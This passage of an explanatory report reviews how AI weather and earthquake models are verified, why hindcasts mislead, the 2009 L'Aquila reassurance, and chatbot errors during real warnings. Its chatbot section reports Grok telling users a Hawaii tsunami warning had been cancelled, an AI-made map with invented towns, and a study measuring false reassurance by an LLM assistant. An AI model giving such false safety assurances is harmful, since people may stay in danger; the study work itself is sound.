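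The two regions together supply about 1,900 position errors, but these come from only about two dozen storms, and a forecast made at noon shares most of its error with the one made at six that morning. They therefore provide less evidence than 1,900 independent errors would. At five days, the Atlantic comparison uses 59 forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, who worked on the verification or supplied later figures, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. This overlap is less of a worry than it would be if the score depended on opinion, because the score is the distance between two recorded positions.

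By September 6, 2026, DeepMind's five-day position errors for the new season were up to 30% smaller than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026), which gives Franklin's figures, rates the model about level with the official forecasts on wind strength. The five-day ranking is the reverse of the Atlantic ranking in 2025, so it would be unwise to treat either as settled. In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin.

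### What forecasters still add

Official forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so their forecasts may also reflect AI predictions. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5 in October 2025, Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's model predicted the path better than any other model, and as well as or slightly better than the official forecast. The official forecasts of wind strength beat all the models up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, forecasters predicted 125. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping forecasters foresee the rapid strengthening. That is compatible with Reinhart's figures, because forecasters can use a model and still improve on it.

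Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. In September 2026 Hurricane Lowell's path shifted east, toward the westernmost Hawaiian islands. DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest overall position error, but they swung erratically before settling, while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner. Such swings are a problem for emergency managers, who may order an evacuation based on one forecast and then see the next one reverse. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. The title of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) suggests that people still make the final decision.

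DeepMind's success doesn't carry over to other AI weather models. The European Centre's AI model showed promise on storm paths in 2025, but WPLG Local 10 describes its wind forecasts as worse than a simple estimate from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. Claude Fable 5 built the paper's correction to fix this in the European model.

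### Severe thunderstorms a week ahead

There is much less public evidence of how well NCAR's forecasts of severe weather a week ahead have performed. NSF NCAR's *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts* explains how they work. Two AI weather models, Pangu-Weather and FengWu, each produce 52 forecasts a day from slightly different starting conditions. For each of these 104 forecasts, another neural network estimates the chance of at least one report of a tornado, hail or damaging wind within 40 kilometres of a given point over 24 hours. This network was trained on forecasts covering 2018 to 2023. In 2026 NCAR added a version based on the average of 64 DeepMind forecasts.

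Snider reports that forecasters would evaluate the system in spring 2026 at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, but gives no scores. In the testbed's annual Spring Forecasting Experiment, which the Storm Prediction Center and the National Severe Storms Laboratory run jointly, forecasters try new tools during the busiest part of the storm season. An invitation to the testbed means that experts think a tool is worth examining, but it is little evidence that the tool is accurate.

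### StormScope and the next two hours

The 2026 experiment did produce ratings for another system, StormScope, which Nvidia developed with scientists from the laboratory. StormScope forecasts what the radar will show over the next few hours. It learned directly from satellite, radar and lightning observations, without using a physical model. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters gave it a median rating of 8 out of 10 in 111 evaluations. They clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, an AI imitation of the Warn-on-Forecast System, the physical model that weather service staff use for forecasts over the same period. They didn't rate the physical model itself.

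Ratings of this kind can reward a forecast for looking like a real storm, so the numerical comparison matters more. Pathak and colleagues trained StormScope on data up to 2023, used 2024 data to choose the final version, and tested it on 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. The table covers radar echoes strong enough to indicate moderate to heavy rain. Forecasts got credit for an echo in roughly the right place, within a square 33 kilometres wide.

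| Minutes ahead | Detected, StormScope | Detected, Warn-on-Forecast | False alarm ratio, StormScope | False alarm ratio, Warn-on-Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 75% | 47% | 25% | 45% |
| 60 | 64% | 40% | 35% | 52% |
| 120 | 50% | 34% | 47% | 55% |

StormScope detects more than the physical model and raises fewer false alarms. Its critical success index, which penalises both misses and false alarms, works out at 0.60 at 30 minutes, against 0.34 for the physical model. It takes about five and a half minutes to produce a two-hour forecast for the contiguous United States. At two hours, neither system detected more than about 10% of the most intense echoes, which indicate very heavy rain or hail.

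Pathak and colleagues checked the probabilities with reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened against the chance the system gave it. A perfectly calibrated system's points all lie on the diagonal. If echoes appeared in 20% of the cases where a system gave a 30% chance, that point would fall below the diagonal. Both systems' points fell below it, so both overestimated the chances, but StormScope's were closer to it at every probability. Pathak and colleagues call StormScope well calibrated, which seems generous. Its 16 parallel forecasts also become too similar to one another at longer lead times, and its advantage has mostly gone by three hours.

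The 929 forecasts come from roughly 60 days that meteorologists had chosen for their severe-weather potential, so they can't be used to estimate how often StormScope would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day. StormScope also doesn't forecast tornadoes, hail size or wind speed. Half an hour before a strong tornado near the Nebraska–Iowa border in April 2025, its forecast showed a pattern suggestive of the rotating storm that produced the tornado, while forecasts from the two systems it was compared with did not. A forecaster would still have had to decide whether that pattern justified a warning.

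### Smooth forecasts and missing extremes

A model can lower its average error by blurring the forecast. Suppose a band of moist air is equally likely to end up over either of two neighbouring counties, and moisture will measure 100 in that county and 0 in the other. A forecast that picks one county is perfect half the time and wrong by 100 in both counties the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. A forecast of 50 for both counties is never right, but its average squared error is 2,500. Training that penalises squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though it never shows the 100 that a tornado forecaster is looking for.

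*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the conditions around ten strong Oklahoma tornadoes from 2013 to 2025. One measure was the air pressure at the height where rising air starts to form cloud. Higher pressure means a lower cloud base, which favours tornadoes. The table shows forecasts made a day ahead. The last column scores how well each model located the most favourable quarter of the values.

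| Model | Typical error (hPa) | Average bias (hPa) | Critical success index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu-Weather | 37.8 | +0.1 | 0.351 |
| FengWu, version 1 | 50.5 | +16.2 | 0.407 |
| FengWu, version 2 | 56.9 | +16.3 | 0.417 |
| FuXi | 50.3 | +14.9 | 0.536 |

Pangu-Weather had the smallest typical error but the worst score in the areas that mattered for tornadoes. Its bias was almost zero because two opposite errors cancelled out. Its values were about 9 hPa too high in the least favourable areas and 25 hPa too low in the most favourable tenth, where the error grew to 37 hPa at three days.

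The other models scored better partly because their values were too high everywhere, which pushed more places over the threshold. When Luo and colleagues added 16 hPa to all of Pangu-Weather's values, its critical success index rose to 0.472, but the same change would increase its mean squared error by about 9%. Neither score would be enough on its own to choose a model for tornado forecasting.

Ten cases is a small sample, and five of them fell within at least one model's training period. The AI models are also older than DeepMind's current one. Only one case included the American physical model. It kept more of the fine structure than the AI models a day ahead, but at seven days it showed no sign of the dangerous conditions, while the AI models still showed a blurred version of them. A blurred signal a week ahead can be useful if forecasters don't mistake its low peak for low danger.

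DeepMind's model and StormScope reduce the problem by generating many distinct outcomes, so a rare extreme can appear in a few of them instead of disappearing into an average. NCAR's second network, trained on the AI models' output, may learn that a muted signal often comes before severe weather, but it can't restore detail that the first models have erased.

Record-breaking weather is even harder to forecast, because a model that learns from the past has few or no examples of it. Luo and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which a European physical model outperformed several AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Melissa tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall, but it isn't a clear counterexample. It is only one storm, and DeepMind's training data covered storms worldwide, so the data may have included others as strong.

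### From hurricane models to frontier models

The hurricane record shows that a system trained on past data, without solving the equations of physics, can beat good physical models and sometimes expert forecasters on storms it has never seen. So even if language models have only learned patterns, that alone doesn't show they can't forecast weather.

The evidence that DeepMind's model can forecast hurricanes doesn't show that a frontier model can. DeepMind's model receives the same kinds of measurement in the same format every time and returns positions and wind speeds. A language model's answer can depend on how someone words the question and which web pages it finds. In AgentCaster, the models also chose which weather maps to open, so two runs on the same day could rest on different evidence.

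Even the hurricane record may not belong entirely to one version of a model, because Google DeepMind put an updated weather model into operation in October 2025. But the company has released the code and weights of both models, so outside researchers can rerun either on old storms. By contrast, a chatbot's developer can replace the model behind it at any time, and users may be unable to go back to the tested version.

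The largest gap is in scored forecasts, because neither AgentCaster nor the general forecasting tests measure how far off a frontier model's forecast of a hurricane's position would be three days before landfall.

The hurricane record would apply to an agent only if the agent ran DeepMind's released model with the right starting data and passed on the forecast unchanged.

Testing a frontier model's own hurricane forecasts would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a fixed version the same data every six hours, record the positions and wind speeds it predicts, and score them alongside the official forecasts under the Hurricane Center's existing rules. The model would first need to beat the center's no-skill baseline, which uses only a storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. The baseline's average position error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 544 kilometres at three days, more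 than four times that of DeepMind's model.

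## Earthquakes and the difference between fitting the past and predicting

Large earthquakes are so rare that a researcher with a new method may wait decades for one in the right region, whereas every hurricane season gives forecasters new storms to test their models on. Most earthquake researchers therefore rely on hindcasts, which test a method on past earthquakes. Hindcasts are weak evidence because someone who already knows the answers can keep adjusting the method, or choosing the examples, until the method appears to work.

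### What would count as a prediction

The US Geological Survey says that no scientists anywhere "have ever predicted a major earthquake" (quoted in Phelan, 2026, *Scientists Used AI to Find Hidden Earthquake Signals*). The agency doesn't expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

To be testable, a prediction must state in advance the earthquake's time, place and magnitude, and which earthquake catalogue will be used to check it. It must also be unlikely to come true by luck. Between August 2007 and August 2018, the California region had 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more, roughly one a week. If they had struck at random, someone who predicted "a magnitude 4 in California next week" would have been right 64% of the time. The real figure is lower because earthquakes cluster. Only one earthquake in the region passed magnitude 7 in those 11 years, so a method for predicting the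 large earthquakes people fear would have had only one to predict.

### How aftershock forecasts work

Seismologists can forecast aftershocks much better than they can forecast the earthquakes that set them off. The standard method is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which treats earthquakes rather like infections. Every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, write the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as

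λ(t) = μ + Σ k(m_j) g(t − t_j)

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The function k gives the number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m_j should trigger, and it rises steeply with magnitude. The function g describes how quickly they die away. Their rate falls roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first.

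Another old rule is that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude. Suppose the model forecasts an average of two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more tomorrow. The average is then 0.2 for magnitude 5 or more and 0.02 for magnitude 6 or more. The formula that turned expected tornadoes into probabilities, P = 1 − e^(−λ), gives an 86% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more and a 2% chance of at least one of magnitude 6 or more.

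In ETAS, a foreshock is an ordinary earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one, and nobody can identify it as a foreshock until the larger one occurs. A burst of small earthquakes therefore raises the chance of a big one, usually from a tiny probability to a small one.

This makes ETAS the right baseline for any new method, which should forecast better than ETAS does from the same catalogue. ETAS already uses increases in small earthquakes before a large one, so finding such an increase isn't a discovery. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States use ETAS or closely related models, so a method that can't outperform it offers them little except perhaps speed.

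### Recording forecasts before the earthquakes

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) aims to make such comparisons fair. It grew out of a project that invited five-year forecasts for California in a common format, according to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009). CSEP went on to run the forecasting programs itself. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes automated models from nine research groups in five countries.

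The procedure leaves very little room to adjust anything afterwards. Participants agree in advance on the region, the magnitudes, the catalogue and the scoring rules. At midnight each program reads the earthquakes recorded so far and issues a forecast for the next 24 hours, without human intervention. Most models use a grid of 7,682 squares, each about 10 kilometres across, and give an expected number of earthquakes for each square and each tenth of a magnitude.

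From 2007 to 2018, earthquake forecasting models for California produced 51,625 forecasts. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues scored the results in August 2026 in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. They concentrated on 21 models that forecast earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more, and tested the forecasts of number, location and magnitude separately.

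For the number, the answer depends heavily on how much random variation the test allows. The simplest assumption, a Poisson distribution, treats earthquakes as independent of one another, so the variance of the count equals its mean, μ. Only two of the 21 models passed on that assumption. A negative binomial distribution allows for clustering by adding a term to the variance:

variance = μ + αμ²

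With that wider allowance, 20 of the 21 passed. An earlier version of the paper, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, reported that about a quarter passed in the same experiment. The wider allowance is more realistic, but it makes the test easy to pass, and one model passed despite overestimating the long-term rate by about 44%. The raw counts are more informative. One version of ETAS forecast 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. A version of STEP, a related aftershock model, forecast 254 over eight years in a smaller area, and 246 occurred.

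Fifteen of the 21 models passed the location test. STEP tended to concentrate its forecasts in too few squares after large earthquakes, while the oldest version of ETAS spread them too widely.

Bayona and colleagues compared models using a logarithmic score. If an earthquake strikes a square to which one model gave a 1% chance and another gave 0.01%, the first model gains ln(100), or about 4.6, over the second. Their benchmark was a fixed map of past earthquakes. Between January 2009 and September 2010, which included two large earthquake sequences, the best models gained almost 5.9 over the benchmark for each square that had an earthquake, which corresponds to roughly 350 times the benchmark's probability. Between October 2016 and August 2018, when California was quieter, the best gain was 1.9, or about seven times the probability. Most of the models' skill comes from data on earthquakes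 that have just happened nearby.

The models had no such information on the day a new sequence began. Every available forecast was too low on the days that four major sequences began, including that of the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, the largest of the decade. Even the best of these models would have given that earthquake a very small chance that day.

The experiment also revealed an apparent software fault. One model's forecast files contained a long-term earthquake rate about 4,600 times the rate its developers had reported. Anyone who read only the developers' description would have missed the discrepancy. A language-model agent that runs forecasting programs could make the same kind of mistake, and comparing its actual output with later events would expose it.

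### Gains that disappeared

Some forecasting methods have beaten the benchmark on past data but not on new earthquakes. After the first California experiment, researchers multiplied its best map by other maps, based on information such as faults, and tuned the combinations to past earthquakes. Several of these hybrids scored significantly better in hindcasts. Bayona and Savran report in *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* that none of the 16 hybrids tested on 40 new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020 was significantly more informative than the original map.

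That doesn't prove that the added information was worthless. Two earthquake clusters, near Hawthorne, Nevada, in 2016 and Ridgecrest, California, in 2019, strongly affected the result. Every model gave them an extremely low probability, and the scoring rule handled clusters badly. But a decade of new earthquakes did show that the hindcasts had inspired too much confidence.

Machine learning has had a similar problem. In 2018, researchers trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur, and it did better than the classical method based on stress in the ground. A year later, other researchers matched its accuracy with a two-parameter model (recounted in Zhu, 2026, *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*). Neural networks that learn from the sequence of past earthquakes have also yet to beat a well-tuned ETAS model consistently on a shared benchmark,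 *EarthquakeNPP* (2024).

Newer systems do somewhat better. Zhu's QuakeGen, which uses the same family of techniques as AI image generators, matched ETAS on daily forecasts for parts of southern California. It also beat a simpler method that the US Geological Survey uses on aftershock sequences worldwide, partly because it learned that aftershocks line up along faults instead of forming a circle. Xiong and colleagues fed ETAS's calculations into a neural network, which improved forecasts of when earthquakes would happen but didn't consistently improve forecasts of their size. The British Geological Survey's *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* reports accuracy similar to that of ETAS, which can take hours or days to run. Speed helps just after a large earthquake, when the aftershock rate is changing fastest.

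The researchers tested QuakeGen and the combined network on past earthquakes that they had kept out of the training data. This is better than scoring a model on its training data, but the researchers can still see the results and try another design. Some studies use a stricter method, called pseudo-prospective testing, which gives a model only the data available before each forecast date, although the outcomes are already known. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a detailed American version of ETAS that was too slow to run every day at the time.

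### What survived in Central Asia

Alim published a full audit of their own earlier claims, which researchers rarely do. The first version of the study had reported that a neural network forecast weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains better than simpler models. In the revision, the network was still about 7% better than a linear model that treated every square of the map alike, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the linear model could give each square its own average. The network had mostly learned that some places have more earthquakes than others. It was also indistinguishable from ETAS in year-by-year tests, and its last remaining advantage came from a single weekly count.

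The result that held up was a better forecast of unusually busy weeks. In a test period of 144 weeks, six weekly counts reached three or more earthquakes. Under standard ETAS, which uses a Poisson distribution, the expected number of such counts was 0.72, about an eighth of the actual number. Adding one parameter for clustering, the α in the variance formula above, raised the expected number to 4.45, which is compatible with six.

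The value of α can greatly change how often a forecast expects several earthquakes in one week. Suppose a place averages 0.05 earthquakes a week. Under a Poisson distribution, a week with three or more should happen about once in 50,000 weeks. With the same average and an illustrative α of 10, it should happen about once in 540 weeks. Someone who checked only the average would find the two forecasts equally good, but the Poisson forecast would badly mislead an emergency planner.

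Alim then tested the finding on earthquakes from January 2024 to September 2026, downloading the data only after deciding how to analyze it. The Poisson forecasts failed again, and all but one of the forecasts that allowed for clustering passed. The paper also reports that three other predictions Alim had recorded beforehand were wrong. The test is weaker than CSEP's procedure because the earthquakes had already happened, but the analysis still had a real chance of failing.

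The audit also measured how easily such studies can produce misleading results. A neural network's results depend partly on the random numbers that start its training. When Alim repeated the training with five different sets of these numbers, five of the six effects in the original results table changed direction. Including earthquakes too small for the instruments to record reliably cut the apparent shortfall in ETAS from a factor of 8.3 to a factor of 2.8.

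### Patterns before large earthquakes

The most eye-catching claims are about precursors, changes that come before a large earthquake and might give it away. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026), in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, looked for them in records of small earthquakes. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each small earthquake, a program calculates 23 or 24 measures of recent activity, such as how tightly earthquakes are packed together, over two distances and two lengths of time.
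2. It links earthquakes that are close in time and space into families.
3. It averages the measures for each family and adds seven that describe the family's shape, which makes about 100 in all.
4. A standard algorithm sorts the families into four or five categories, without being told when the large earthquake happened.

One category of tightly packed, energetic earthquake families appeared mainly in the run-up to three large earthquakes. The run-up lasted about eight months for the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in 2023, a few months for L'Aquila in Italy in 2009 and two weeks for Iquique in Chile in 2014.

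The researchers picked those three because earlier studies had already found a build-up of activity before them. They also tried five sorting algorithms on the Turkish data, found two whose categories fitted the known history, and kept one of those. The results were weaker for two other earthquakes. Before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy, activity changed in the final two months, but the same change had occurred in earlier years without a large earthquake. In Noto, Japan, the most alarming category appeared right after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and activity had become less alarming by the time the magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck on January 1, 2024.

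Karimpouli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect an earthquake with no build-up, and that they had few families to work with. They also simulated live use by fitting the categories to early years and moving forward in time. The three build-ups stood out again, but the researchers had developed the method on these same earthquakes. The number of false alarms is missing. To get it, they would have to run the method without changing it on many faults for many years, including all the places where nothing happened.

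Searching through many patterns makes false discoveries likely, even if every pattern is meaningless. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns, perhaps 100 measures over ten lengths of time, and each is present 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to large earthquakes. The chance that a given pattern was present before each of three past earthquakes is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The chance that at least one pattern was present before all three grows with the number searched.

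| Independent patterns searched | Chance that at least one preceded all three earthquakes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Someone could truthfully report that the winning pattern had preceded every earthquake studied, yet it would have only a 10% chance of being present before the next one. This isn't an estimate of how likely Karimpouli and colleagues' result is to be luck, because many of their measures overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent ones, and the build-ups in Turkey, Italy and Chile were real increases in activity. It is still unknown whether such a build-up predicts the next earthquake better than ETAS does.

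The AI study that Phelan describes found 92 slow movements on the San Andreas Fault near Parkfield, California, in data from 2009 to 2016. These movements often coincided with tiny earthquakes. The finding may help explain how faults build up stress, but the study didn't predict any large earthquake.

### No prospective test of a language model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a prospective test of a language model's earthquake forecasts. Alim used Claude to write code, check the analysis and draft the text, but not to make forecasts.

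Hindcasts are even weaker evidence for a language model, which may reproduce details of the Kahramanmaraş, Ridgecrest and Noto earthquakes from its training data, or identify their foreshocks in an unlabelled list. A prospective test avoids this problem and would be easy to set up. A fixed version of the model could receive the day's catalogue at midnight and fill in the same forecast grid as ETAS. A few years with many earthquakes might be enough to compare their aftershock forecasts, but not to judge a claim about magnitude 7 earthquakes in one region.

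Until such a test exists, no track record supports a chatbot's claim that a large earthquake will strike on a particular date or that no earthquake is coming.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila for months when a magnitude 4.1 shock struck on March 30, 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had been warning of a larger earthquake based on radon gas measurements, and residents were frightened. The next day the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government, met in the city.

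Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. The reporter suggested that people could relax over a glass of wine, and De Bernardinis agreed. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

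The explanation about energy was wrong. An earthquake two magnitudes larger releases about 1,000 times as much energy, so it would take around 1,000 shocks like the one on March 30 to release as much energy as one magnitude 6.1 earthquake. If anything, the small shocks had made a large one more likely, as ETAS implies.

At 3:32 am on April 6, a magnitude 6.1 earthquake killed 309 people. Local families had long spent the night outdoors after strong tremors. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have done the same but had stayed inside because of the reassurance.

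In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public, though many people abroad thought the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

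Even a perfect ETAS forecast would probably have given a low probability that week. If the chance of a destructive earthquake had risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, "unlikely" would still have been true and "no danger" would have been false, but neither phrase would have told people that the risk was 100 times higher than usual. The official reassurance also did not distinguish between a mayor, who could reasonably decide not to evacuate a city at one in 1,000, and a family in an old stone house, who could reasonably decide to spend an uncomfortable night in the car.

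The scientists knew how uncertain the situation was, but the person on television was an official whose job included keeping the public calm. A spokesperson reporting a low probability should give the number, say whether it has risen and leave people room to act on it. According to Bayona and colleagues, Italy's geophysics institute has calculated such probabilities for the coming week every midnight since 2013, and again after any earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. Someone still has to explain these numbers to people who are woken by a tremor and want to know whether it is safe to go back to bed, and those people may now ask a chatbot.

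## Chatbots and generated graphics during real warnings

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. People on the coasts in its path asked chatbots whether they were safe, and some answers were wrong about whether a warning was in force.

### The tsunami warning for Hawaii

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), the National Weather Service office in Honolulu that issues Hawaii's tsunami alerts, has published its bulletins from that day. All times are in Hawaii Standard Time.

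| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:25 pm | Earthquake |
| 1:33 pm | Tsunami watch, with the first wave possible at 7:17 pm |
| 2:43 pm | Tsunami warning replaces the watch |
| 3:51 pm | Bulletin continues the warning |
| 8:00 pm | Bulletin reports waves reaching Hawaii |
| 8:09 pm | Gauge at Kahului, Maui, reads 1.74 metres above normal sea level |
| 10:38 pm | Advisory replaces the warning |
| 8:58 am next day | Advisory ends |

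That evening Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told a user that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm because there were no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. The center issued no bulletin at 3:23. By then two deep-ocean gauges had already recorded the tsunami, one of them at 90 centimetres, and tsunami waves are usually much larger at the coast.

The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, reprinted from the news site SFGATE, reports that Grok repeatedly told users the warning was over and cited its sources incorrectly. Yet four minutes after the reply that mentioned 3:23, it correctly told another user that the warning was active and evacuations were under way. A tester who asked only once could have recorded either result. X didn't respond to SFGATE's questions, so it is unclear whether Grok copied a false post, confused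 Hawaii with somewhere else or made up the cancellation.

Users also complained about the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, but the evidence for these complaints is weaker. At least one critic had forced a summary to appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so an ordinary search might not have produced it. Google replied that its search results update automatically from fresh web content and that it now showed a dedicated alert for the tsunami.

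*AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated videos of giant waves that spread false alarm the same evening. The videos appeared within minutes, and many drew millions of views. The real tsunami did no major damage, and neither article mentions anyone who stayed on the shore because of Grok.

### Invented towns and an inaccurate hurricane graphic

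Warning services do not control Grok, but official offices have also published AI errors. On Saturday, January 3, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*), the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. Its map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and larger gusts missing "Whata Bod", two towns that do not exist. Mellen reports in *'Whata Bod'* that the agency confirmed the office had used AI to create the base map. The office deleted the post on Monday, the day the *Washington Post* asked about it.

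There is no sign that the wind forecast itself was wrong, and the winds were fairly mild. Anyone who knew the area could have caught the map's error before it went out. On a tornado map, the same error could leave residents unable to tell whether they were in the storm's path. The Rapid City, South Dakota, office posted an image on November 25 that also had misspelled place names and Google's Gemini logo, though the agency didn't confirm that AI had made it. The agency said it doesn't commonly use AI for public material but doesn't prohibit it.

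The error in a third case, from October 2026, would have been harder for a layperson to spot. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds, because he wanted local people to focus on the risk. "It did what he wanted it to do," said Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, but the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. Myers heard about it from a meteorologist, so the account is second-hand. Most emergency agencies don't let staff use generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts in the field think many already do.

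These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because people share screenshots of alarming mistakes and rarely of correct answers. If Grok gave 20 false replies that evening, they could have been half of 40 replies or 0.1% of 20,000. Measuring the rate requires a record of all the answers.

### Replaying real alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, published in November 2026, is a small record of this kind. Its author, the independent researcher Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, built Stormwise, a voice assistant that advises people on preparing for bad weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen tried a version with no access to official alerts. It stated that there were no alerts, but the National Weather Service had issued two.

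To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen automatically saved alerts and weather conditions for 67 cities from October 19 to 23, 2026. This produced 117 saved cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 in American cities with none, and 16 outside the United States. Fadurudeen then ran every case through Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five ways. The "production" prompt contains the instructions Stormwise normally uses, and the neutral prompt leaves out their guidance on what to do when there are no alerts.

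| Version | Sees alerts | False reassurance | Alarm on quiet cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production prompt | Yes | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt | Yes | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Neutral prompt | No | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) |
| Neutral prompt, plus an instruction to admit that it can't see alerts | No | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Bare question, with no weather data | No | 0 of 69 | – |

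When asked only how to prepare in a given city, the model always replied by asking what the user was preparing for, so the zero in the last row isn't a success.

An answer counted as false reassurance if it claimed that there was no alert or no hazard. All 57 falsely reassuring answers did so indirectly, by describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat. None stated that no alert existed, so neither the Tucson error nor anything like Grok's invented cancellation recurred in the replay. Many of the other answers given without alerts were also poor. Under the neutral prompt, 19 of the 69 discussed the wrong hazard, seven played down the right one, and only 17 dealt with the right hazard properly.

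Because every version faced the same cases, Fadurudeen could compare them case by case with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two versions differ:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

Here b is the number of cases where only the first version gave false reassurance, and c is the number where only the second did. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20. When the first version is the neutral prompt without alerts and the second is the same prompt with alerts, b is 26 and c is 0, which gives 24.0, so supplying the alerts clearly reduced false reassurance.

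When the model was instructed to admit that it couldn't see alerts, 9 answers stopped giving false reassurance (b) and 14 started (c), which gives a test statistic of only 0.7. Of the 69 answers, 12 disclosed that the model couldn't see alerts, compared with none before, but 31 described calm conditions or no immediate threat. With so few cases, the instruction's effect on false reassurance could be anything from a cut of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 21. Fadurudeen cites a study of failing software tools in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%, and can explain the contrast only by differences in the set-up.

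### What the assistant did on quiet days

The 87.5% false-alarm rate for the neutral prompt with alerts counts any severity rating above "none", and 27 of the 28 false alarms were rated "minor". If only ratings of "moderate" or higher count, that version raised one false alarm in 32 quiet cases, while each of the two neutral versions without alerts raised 15. Access to the alerts therefore prevented most of the serious false alarms as well as the false reassurance.

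Stormwise's production prompt includes an instruction to say plainly when there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. In a follow-up experiment with a preregistered hypothesis, Fadurudeen added only that instruction to the neutral prompt, and alarms on quiet cases fell from 28 to 10. Removing it from the production prompt raised alarms only from zero to one, so something else in that prompt must have a similar effect.

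An instruction like this is dangerous if the connection to the alert service fails and the software passes on an empty list, because the model will then plainly report that there are no alerts. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked", as Stormwise already does for places outside the United States.

Two other faults had little to do with the model's judgement. All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the dataset were test messages, which Fadurudeen noticed only because the model identified one as a test. Stormwise doesn't filter out test messages, so it could present one to a user as a real warning. The production version also returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because the answers exceeded a length limit.

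### How far to trust the replay

None of the 66 answers contained false reassurance, but by the study's own estimate the true rate could be as high as 5.5%. The 69 alert cases also come from only 59 separate events.

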